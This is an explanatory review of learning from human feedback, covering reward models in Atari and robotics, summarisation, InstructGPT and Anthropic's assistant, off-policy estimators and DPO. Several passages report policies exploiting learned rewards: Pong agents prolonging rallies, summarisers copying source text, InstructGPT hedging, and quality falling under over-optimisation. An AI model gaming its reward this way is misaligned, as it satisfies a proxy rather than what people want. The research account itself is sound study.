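In the main experiments, the researchers hid the true reward from the policy and used it only to measure the results. They also covered the on-screen score in the Atari games. People gave 700 labels for each of eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Contractors did most of the labelling, but one of the researchers labelled two of the robotics tasks. Each label took three to five seconds, so labelling a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

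In the robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 labels nearly matched policies trained with the true reward. On one task, human labels worked better than the same number of labels generated from the true reward, because the contractors had been told to prefer robots that stood upright, and this preference helped the policy learn to move.

The Atari results were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels did not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In most games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free labels.

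In other runs, simulated robots learned behaviours for which no reward function existed. The hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these runs don't show how well contractors would have taught the same skills.

People judged less than 1% of what the policies did. An Atari policy trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little.

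#### When the labels stopped

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. Performance was poor even though the labels contained no human mistakes, because a program generated them from the true reward. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

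This happened because the early clips showed an untrained policy, and as the policy improved, it reached situations that those clips did not include. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

Language models usually start from a better position than the Atari policies, which began by acting at random. A language model has been pretrained on text, and often fine-tuned on good examples, before anyone compares its responses. The early responses that people label are therefore more likely to resemble what the trained policy will write. This may explain why ending label collection early made no clear difference in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, though it did in their summarisation tasks.

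#### The argument for a reward predictor

Christiano and colleagues said they fitted a reward predictor because reinforcement learning needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person could grade. For the same reason, they rejected methods that learn only while a trainer is giving feedback. They estimated that the predictor reduced the amount of human feedback needed about a thousandfold.

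This is an argument against having people label each new piece of behaviour. It doesn't apply to a policy that learns directly from the stored comparisons, because such a policy would need no additional labels. The experiments varied many parts of the method, including the number of predictors, the length of the clips and the choice of comparisons, but every version trained on human feedback or its simulated equivalent had a reward predictor.

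One of these tests also bears on the choice between ratings and comparisons. The researchers fitted the predictor to each clip's exact total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. The translation ratings used by Kreutzer and colleagues had a fixed range, which may partly explain why they worked better than comparisons.

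#### From a method to a research programme

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people first recorded themselves playing, then compared clips of the policy's play while it trained. The recordings gave the policy a better starting point than random play. Supervised fine-tuning later served the same purpose for language models.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed extending reward modelling to tasks that people can't judge unaided. They planned to train models that help with the evaluation, then use the improved evaluations to train more capable models, and they called this recursive reward modelling. Later papers cite their paper for this plan and for the aim of making a model act according to its user's intentions, an aim that Ouyang and colleagues adopted for InstructGPT. The paper is a research agenda, so it argues for reward models but includes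 no experiment that tests them against an alternative.

### From writing style to summaries

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pretrained language models in 2019. Researchers had already used reinforcement learning to raise scores on automatic measures of text quality, such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Ziegler and colleagues regarded such measures as poor substitutes for human judgement, and one of their results supports this. They trained one policy to write happy continuations of stories using 5,000 human comparisons, and another using a program that recognises positive product reviews. People preferred the first policy's text 77% of the time. Policies trained with 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons did about as well as the one trained with 5,000.

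Summarisation was harder. With 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries unchanged from the original text. It chose what to copy, skipping greetings and other openings that carried no information. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the policy's summaries.

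One advantage of copying was accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the figures were only 8 and 19, because it often mixed up names or combined sentences wrongly. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied text as a quick way to find accurate summaries.

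A more accurate reward model would not have solved this problem, because the labels favoured copying. Training a policy directly on the same labels would also have encouraged copying.

The researchers also tried using one network as both the reward model and the policy, hoping that training on each task would help with the other. The policy needed far more training than the reward model, so keeping the reward model up to date throughout meant reusing its small set of labels many times, which made it overfit. They went back to separate networks.

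Collecting labels throughout training gave the best summaries but was difficult to manage. A fault in one part of the system could stop everything, and the reward model could learn from a careless labeller's choices before the researchers noticed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches and training a new reward model and policy after each one.

#### Better labels and larger models

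*Learning to summarize from human feedback* followed that advice. The researchers trained labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed those who did poorly. Before reading the original post and comparing two summaries of it, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped them notice ambiguities. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

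The project collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size to the references 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better than the smaller one, and people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for their greater length. Without further training, it also wrote summaries of news articles almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned for that task.

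"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives unusually direct evidence of what its reward models learned. When labellers made small improvements to summaries, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the roles of the people in a summary were swapped, the model scored the correct version higher 97.2% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Doubling the number of labels raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels would add only about 3 points.

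One test comes close to comparing a reward model with a policy's own probabilities as measures of summary quality. For pairs of summaries from the policies trained with feedback, the researchers checked which summary had the higher probability under the supervised model. The more probable summary was the one people preferred no more often than chance, while the reward models matched people's choices 62% of the time. But the supervised model was not trained on the human comparisons, so the test shows the value of that data, not of a separate reward model.

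The paper's main baseline was supervised fine-tuning on summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality written summaries, which would have made the test fairer. They argued that reward modelling was still more promising for tasks where good examples take great skill or time to produce. The paper also showed that quality eventually fell as a policy was optimised further against the reward model.

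### Chat assistants

Summarisation is a single task, and people broadly agree on what makes a summary good. In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the method to assistants that respond to almost any request.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They then replaced their reward models and policies roughly once a week, using labels on newer models' responses. Later researchers often cite the paper for its account of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and for its public dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used to study conflicting aims.

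Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and took most of the prompts from people using OpenAI's models. Nearly half of these prompts were requests to generate text, and only 4% were for summarisation. The contractors' rankings of responses yielded between 198,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. The researchers also trained the policy on prompts that had no human labels, using the reward model to score its responses. Direct training on stored labels cannot use such prompts.

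The paper's best-known result is that labellers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks that required working only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

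GPT-3 was a weak baseline for judging the reward model, because it had received no fine-tuning. InstructGPT was trained on written examples as well as rankings, and the examples alone brought a substantial improvement. A better baseline is the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time. This margin still reflects several changes, since InstructGPT also had more labels, more prompts and training on its own responses.

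Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into this training. They found that this worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

As in the earlier summarisation work, the labels affected the policy's faults. InstructGPT often hedged when a question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because they had asked labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model had learned to score hedging highly in general.

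### What each experiment compared

Later papers tend to cite Christiano and colleagues for learning a reward from comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues for applying this to language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* for showing that models trained this way can beat much larger supervised ones. They often credit Ouyang and colleagues with the three-stage recipe of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning (for example, *InstructionCP*, a 2024 paper on adapting models to new languages). Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were following the two earlier OpenAI papers on language models.

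The table lists the main baselines in each paper, and whether its main experiments included a policy trained directly on the same human labels.

| Paper | Human labels | Main baselines | Direct training on the same labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone | Key presses from 28 trainers, not counted | Programs learning from the game's own score | No |
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game | Training with the true reward | No |
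| Kreutzer and colleagues | Judgements of 800 translations | Starting system, supervised fine-tuning | Yes, but the reward estimator had extra data |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Original model, supervised fine-tuning, copying the opening | No |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 64,832 comparisons | Supervised fine-tuning, human-written summaries, ROUGE | No |
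| Bai and colleagues | About 86,000 comparisons in the first round | Models without RLHF | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | GPT-3, supervised fine-tuning | No |

These papers all predate DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, but simpler forms of direct training were available. The researchers could have fine-tuned a model on only the responses people chose, or adapted the direct method from the translation study, which Ziegler and colleagues cite.

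Christiano and colleagues said they used a reward model to avoid asking a person to judge everything a policy did, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gave the expense of written examples as a reason. Training directly on the stored comparisons also avoids both problems, so neither reason favors a reward model over direct training.

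## The trade-off in learning only from labelled responses

A policy trained only on labelled responses doesn't depend on a reward model's predictions about unlabelled ones. But the labelled responses came from an earlier model, which may produce them with very different probabilities from the policy being trained. The same problem arises in many kinds of data that record outcomes only for the choices that were made, and statisticians studied it well before chat models were fine-tuned. A website can record whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. A hospital can record how patients fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on the alternatives.

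### Two ways to estimate a policy's value

The value of a policy is the average reward that its responses would earn. Training tries to raise this value, so it needs to estimate the value from labels on another policy's responses. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares two common ways to do this.

The direct method fits a model to the labels and averages its predictions over the responses the new policy would give. Importance weighting averages the labels themselves, but first multiplies each one by a weight. The weight is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data, so a response that the new policy would write twice as often counts twice. Write $\pi$ for the new policy, $\mu$ for the policy that produced the data, $\hat r$ for the fitted model and $r_i$ for the label on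 the $i$-th of $n$ responses. The two estimates are then

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i, y), \qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

The reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF is a form of the direct method, because it uses a fitted model to score the policy's responses. Direct preference optimisation is not a form of the direct method, despite its name.

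Dudík and colleagues compare the problem to an opinion survey that some people don't answer. A pollster can predict the missing answers from age, sex and income, which corresponds to the direct method. Or the pollster can estimate how likely each kind of person was to reply and give more weight to answers from those who were less likely to reply.

The two methods are prone to different kinds of error. An estimate is biased if its average over many possible datasets differs from the true value, and it has high variance if it changes a lot from one dataset to the next. The direct method usually has low variance, because a fitted model smooths out the noise in individual labels. Its bias is the model's average error on the responses the new policy would produce. More labels reduce this bias only if they improve the model on those responses, and a model fitted without regard to the new policy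 may be most accurate on responses the policy never produces.

Importance weighting has no bias under two conditions. The trainer must know the probabilities under which the data arose, and the old policy must have had some chance of producing every response that the new one can produce, a condition called overlap. The old probabilities then cancel:

$$\sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

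However, the variance can be very high because a response that was rare in the data but is common under the new policy gets a huge weight.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. An old policy generated 100 responses, and a person recorded whether they approved of each one. The new policy strongly favours C, which the old policy hardly ever gave.

| | Probability under the old policy | True approval rate | Probability under the new policy | Importance weight |
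|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Response B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Response C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 80 |

The new policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82.

A model that has learned almost entirely from A and B might predict an approval rate of 0.5 for C as well. The direct method then estimates the new policy's value at 0.50, which is 0.32 too low. If the model had instead learned from other prompts that people like responses such as C, it could predict 0.9, and the direct method would be exactly right without any labels on C.

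The importance-weighted estimate depends on how often C appears. There is a 37% chance that C never appears, and the estimate is then about 0.1, since only the labels on A and B contribute. The estimate is also about 0.1 if C appears once and the rater rejects it. If the rater approves, that one label adds 80/100, and the estimate is about 0.9. If C appears twice and raters approve both times, the estimate is about 1.7, which is impossible for an approval rate. The average over all possible datasets is exactly 0.82, but a trainer has only one dataset.

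With 100 labels, the biased method is more accurate. Its error is always 0.32, while importance weighting has a root-mean-square error of 0.75. Importance weighting becomes more accurate only above about 560 labels, and only if the model still predicts 0.5 for C. By then C would have appeared five or six times, so a refitted model would probably have improved too.

### Combining a model with weighted labels

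The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the labels to correct the model's errors. Each correction is the difference between a label and the model's prediction, multiplied by the importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i, y) + \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\big)\right]$$

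In the example, the estimate is 0.5 when C never appears, because no label shows that the model is wrong about C. Each time C appears and a rater approves, the label exceeds the prediction by 0.5, which adds 80 × 0.5/100 = 0.4 to the estimate. The table assumes, as before, that raters approve of C whenever it appears and of A and B half the time. The last two columns allow for every possible set of labels.

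| Estimator | C never appears | C appears once | C appears twice | Average over all datasets | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method, with C predicted at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Importance weighting | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, weights capped at 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.26 |

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the sampling probabilities are right. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that if both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Suppose the trainer believes that C's probability under the old policy was 0.02 when it was 0.01, and so gives C a weight of 40. On average, importance weighting is then too low by 0.36, the direct method by 0.32, and the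 doubly robust estimator by only 0.16.

The doubly robust estimator can be noisy even when the model is accurate. If the model correctly predicted 0.9 for C, the direct method would have no error, while the doubly robust estimator would still have a typical error of 0.24. The correction would be zero on average, but each rater's yes or no would differ from 0.9, and a weight of 80 would magnify that difference.

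The last row of the table shows a common compromise. Capping the weights at 20 brings back some bias (the average estimate is 0.58) but reduces variance enough to give the lowest typical error of the four. The best cap depends on how wrong the model is, which the trainer usually doesn't know.

Training adds another difficulty because the fitted model and the new policy must both be independent of the labels used for the estimate. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) points out that a policy computed from the same data violates this condition, for both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator. In the example, a policy that always answers C has a true value of 0.9. Importance weighting estimates its value at 0 if C never appears, 1.0 after one approval and 2.0 after two. A search for the policy with the highest estimate would therefore select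 one that never answers C or one that always does, depending on one or two labels.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. They hid the correct class and revealed only whether one class, picked at random, was correct. The direct method had a large bias. Importance weighting and the doubly robust method had none, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. On all nine datasets, classifiers trained on doubly robust estimates were better than those trained with importance weighting.

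The test is a weak guide to language models for two reasons. The fitted model was linear, which put the direct method at a disadvantage. Also, no dataset had more than 26 classes and the program chose among them with equal probability, so no weight could exceed 26.

### Why text makes the weights worse

The importance weight of a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, compared with about 0.00004 if every token becomes 5% less likely. Small changes in a policy can therefore leave almost all the weight on a few responses.

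As *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) explains, training programs usually apply a separate ratio to each token instead of multiplying the ratios together. This keeps the estimates stable, but it is only an approximation, because the ratio for a token late in the response leaves out how much the policy has changed the probability of the tokens before it.

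Researchers have nevertheless applied both importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator to language models. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses ratings of single texts instead of comparisons. Ordinary ratings can mislead because readers choose what they read. People who use hate speech, for example, are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. Assigning texts to readers at random removes this problem.

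Causal preference optimisation (CPO) trains the policy to maximise the importance-weighted average of randomly assigned ratings. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model's predictions for many unrated texts. That model can be fitted to ordinary, non-random ratings, because the randomly assigned ratings correct its predictions.

Lin and colleagues compared the two methods with training on the fitted model's predictions alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and had GPT-4 judge the results on 2,000 prompts per dataset:

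- **Hate speech.** The aim was to write less hateful comments. DR-CPO beat training on the model's predictions alone by a statistically significant margin. Its lead over CPO narrowly missed significance.
- **Hong Kong.** The aim was to write texts that increase American support for the territory's democracy protesters. CPO did best, and training on predictions alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the texts. The fitted model was a linear regression on counts of word categories, and it predicted readers' responses poorly.
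- **Reversed ratings.** The researchers flipped the sign of every Hong Kong rating used to fit the model. Training on its predictions alone became significantly worse, but DR-CPO did not.

The results fit the theory, since the fitted model helped when it was good and hurt when it was bad. But they do not test ordinary RLHF, because the version that relied on predictions alone reweighted texts from a fixed model to save computation. Both unstable weights and the fitted model's errors therefore affected its results. CPO and DR-CPO used estimated sampling probabilities because these worked better in practice than the known ones, so the guarantee of no bias depends on how accurate the estimates are. GPT-4 was also a rough judge of the Hong Kong texts. Its agreement with people was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though people agreed with one another even less, at 0.17.

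#### The same idea for comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues adapted the estimator to preference labels in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025). They estimate how often people would prefer the new policy's response over the reference model's. With importance weighting, each labelled pair contributes half the weight of the chosen response. The doubly robust version starts with a preference model's predictions and uses the weighted labels to correct them.

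They derived upper bounds on how far each kind of training falls short of the best policy, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model holds. For PPO with a reward model, the bound grows with the reward model's error. For DPO, it grows with the error in the assumed reference model, which may not be the model that wrote the labelled responses. For their own method, it grows with the product of the two errors, so errors of 0.1 in each would contribute on the order of 0.01. The bounds assume that the importance weights stay below some constant, but they don't show the size of that constant, which could be very large for long responses.

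Xu and colleagues first tested the estimator on film reviews, using a program to label responses so that they knew the right answer. With 1,500 pairs, the error was close to zero when both the preference model and the reference model were right. The estimator still did well when only one of them was wrong. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers and also used the wrong reference model, the error was much larger, and adding pairs beyond 800 hardly helped.

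They then trained policies and had GPT-4o compare the responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, their method clearly beat PPO and DPO, and won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. They had chosen this task because the available reference model didn't match the labelled data, a mismatch their method should tolerate better than DPO does. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version with a Bradley–Terry reward model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but did about as well as DPO. A version whose preference model didn't assume Bradley–Terry did best.

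Like RLHF, this method needs a fitted preference model and generates new responses during training, so it doesn't learn only from labelled responses. It also has to cap the importance weights. Its success is evidence for correcting a fitted model with real labels, but not for doing without the model.

#### When some bias is worth accepting

Other researchers use human labels to correct the cheaper labels produced by a judge model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) does this for DPO, correcting for biases such as favouring long answers or whichever answer comes first. Collecting more labels from the judge can't remove these biases, because the errors they cause don't average out.

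*ABC-Align* (2026) argues against requiring the correction to be unbiased. It cites a proof that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many of the judge's labels are available. ABC-Align therefore accepts a controlled amount of bias to reduce variance, the same trade-off that made the capped weights do best in the worked example. It outperformed the alternatives at every proportion of true labels tested, and its lead was largest when true labels were scarcest.

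### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO avoids importance weights altogether. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

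The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the difference between the rewards of two responses to that prompt, which is all that the Bradley–Terry model uses:

$$r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

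DPO substitutes the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, for $\pi^*$ and puts this difference into the reward model's loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Minimising the loss fits this reward to the labels, and the trained model is already the optimal policy for it, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

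In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy for $\beta = 1$ has implicit rewards of −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Each is 0.68 below the original reward because $\log Z(x) = 0.68$. Consecutive rewards still differ by 1.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form loses no generality. Under mild conditions, every reward function has a policy whose implicit reward differs from it by an amount that depends only on the prompt. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same best policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there are enough data to fit it perfectly.

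#### Why the weights stay small

The gradient of DPO's loss shows what each label does. For each pair, training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a strength of

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{chosen}}\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. This factor is largest when the policy ranks the pair wrongly, and it can never exceed $\beta$. The ratio of new to old probabilities appears only inside a logarithm. A ratio of 80, which made the estimates in the worked example so erratic, contributes only 0.44 to the implicit reward when $\beta$ is 0.1. The factor also matters for stability. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out and gave every pair the same strength, the model could degenerate.

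DPO stays stable because it doesn't estimate the new policy's value. Its loss measures how well the policy's implicit rewards explain the labels, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, whether or not the policy would still write those responses. This keeps the variance low but gives no guarantee about responses outside the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) puts importance weights back into DPO-type losses to reduce the mismatch between the dataset and what the policy now writes, so the method has to control the weights' variance again.

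### What DPO leaves to the policy

If people had compared only A and B in the worked example and liked them equally, DPO's loss would depend only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for A and B. A policy with probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 for A, B and C would have the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second answers C most of the time. No label covers C, so its probability would depend on how the parameter updates for A and B happened to affect it.

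RLHF would distinguish between these two policies. If the old policy is the reference model, their KL divergences from it are 0.02 and 3.19, so the penalty strongly favours the first unless the reward model scores C highly. That score would also be a guess, since the reward model has no labels on C either. But RLHF makes the guess explicit as a score and uses it to adjust the policy whenever the policy writes C during training. With DPO, the probability of C depends on how the policy itself generalises.

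*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes a theoretical result of this kind. It measures coverage by the average importance weight of the responses a policy would write, which is 64 for the new policy in the worked example. DPO and similar methods need this average to be limited for every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs that only for the best policy, because it also gets a training signal on the responses it generates.

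#### Overfitting to a single label

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, found another drawback of leaving out the reward model. When the labels on a pair all agree, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is infinite, and the matching policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Labels can all agree even when people's preferences differ. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels on the pair will all agree about half the time, and many datasets have only one label per pair.

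A reward model's loss has the same infinite target, but trainers regularise the model and stop training early, so its scores stay moderate and the KL penalty still works. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection. They acknowledge that stopping DPO early also helps, so the difference depends partly on how carefully people train. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's loss with a squared loss that has a finite target for the gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

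Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues proposed in *KTO* (2024), learns from single responses that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs either.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, raise a different objection to DPO, IPO and a wide class of similar losses. They prove that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. This happens because almost any set of labels lets the policy reduce the loss by moving away from the reference model, however good that model is. The exact solution of the RLHF objective also changes the reference probabilities wherever the rewards differ, even if those probabilities were already right, so this limitation is not an argument for a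 separate reward model.

### The case for doing without a reward model

The best argument for learning only from the labelled responses is that a reward model can't add any information about what people want. It learns from the same labels and usually starts from the same kind of pretrained model as the policy. The policy could in principle infer anything the reward model infers about an unlabelled response. In InstructGPT, the largest policy was trained on scores from a much smaller, weaker reward model.

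Fitting a reward model also adds a source of error. Every DPO update comes from a choice somebody made, whereas most RLHF updates come from predicted scores, and the policy can move towards responses for which those predictions are wrong. DPO has its own form of over-optimisation, but its training data stay fixed, so a trainer can inspect every pair before training starts.

DPO needs much less memory and computation than RLHF with PPO, which usually keeps four models in use: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the model that estimates expected reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. Since the responses never change, a trainer can compute the reference probabilities once and then remove the reference model from memory. DPO also generates no text during training. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, generating text is what makes RLHF slow.

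Generating text is especially expensive for AI agents, whose responses can involve long series of searches and other actions. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent with DPO for this reason. An earlier version of the agent attempted each task several times. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring attempts with the two lowest, which gave them about 21,000 pairs after filtering. They then used DPO to train the agent on these pairs without further interaction.

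Ethayarajh and colleagues offer some evidence that learned rewards matter less than people often assume. They trained policies on fixed data with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. This crude signal did as well as DPO for six of seven models and did worse only for the largest, at 30 billion parameters. But neither method improved much on supervised fine-tuning for models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is useful only for the larger models. They also didn't train a policy with a reward model.

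The information argument shows that the policy could learn everything the reward model learns from the labels, but not that training on pairs would teach it all of that. Learning to recognise a good response may take fewer labels than learning to write one, even for networks that start from the same weights. The argument is most reliable when the labelled responses came from the initial policy and training changes that policy only a little, because the importance weights are then close to 1 and there is little to extrapolate. As the policy moves further from its starting point, training requires some way to judge responses that nobody has labelled.

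## Labelling new responses as they are produced

A trainer can have each new response labelled during training instead of estimating its quality. The labeller can be a paid rater, a user of the product, a language model prompted to judge responses, or an automatic checker.

### What fresh labels fix

Fresh labels are always for responses from the current policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the old policy produced C only about once in 100 responses. If raters instead label 100 responses from the new policy, C appears about 80 times and every importance weight is 1. The plain average of the labels is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, with a typical error of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for the best estimator using the old labels.

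Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* that a reward model fitted in advance doesn't remove the mismatch between old responses and new ones. Accurate scores for new responses can also be far more useful than a reward model's estimates, as they were in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study.

The drawback is that labels go out of date. After enough updates, the policy writes different responses, which need new labels. Guo and colleagues found that a small model's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 updates with 128 comparisons each, or about 256,000 comparisons. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 4,300 hours to label them, or more than two years of full-time work.

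### Paid raters and live users

Because of this cost, paid raters seldom label responses one at a time during training. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) calls it impractical to wait for a label before choosing the next comparison. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) says that human labelling is easier to organise when trainers pick the comparisons in advance. Human labels therefore tend to arrive in large batches, and between batches the policy has to learn from stored pairs or from a reward model's scores.

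A product's users can supply labels without being paid. A programmer who accepts or dismisses a suggested line of code has labelled that suggestion. These labels concern the current policy's responses to the prompts people actually send, whereas Guo and colleagues tested only prompts like those in their training data. A user normally sees one response, so the label is a yes or no, which suits policy-gradient training or a method such as KTO.

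One person can't produce 256,000 labels. Guo and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a single user would take several fundamental advances. A popular service that gives a million responses a day would collect 256,000 labels in about 26 days if users accepted or rejected one response in a hundred. But users choose which responses to react to, so their labels can mislead in the same way as ratings from readers who choose what to read. Users also judge only what they notice, so they may accept code with a hidden fault.

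### Prompted judges

A language model can label quickly enough to keep pace with training. In the method Guo and colleagues call online AI feedback, each update has three steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt.
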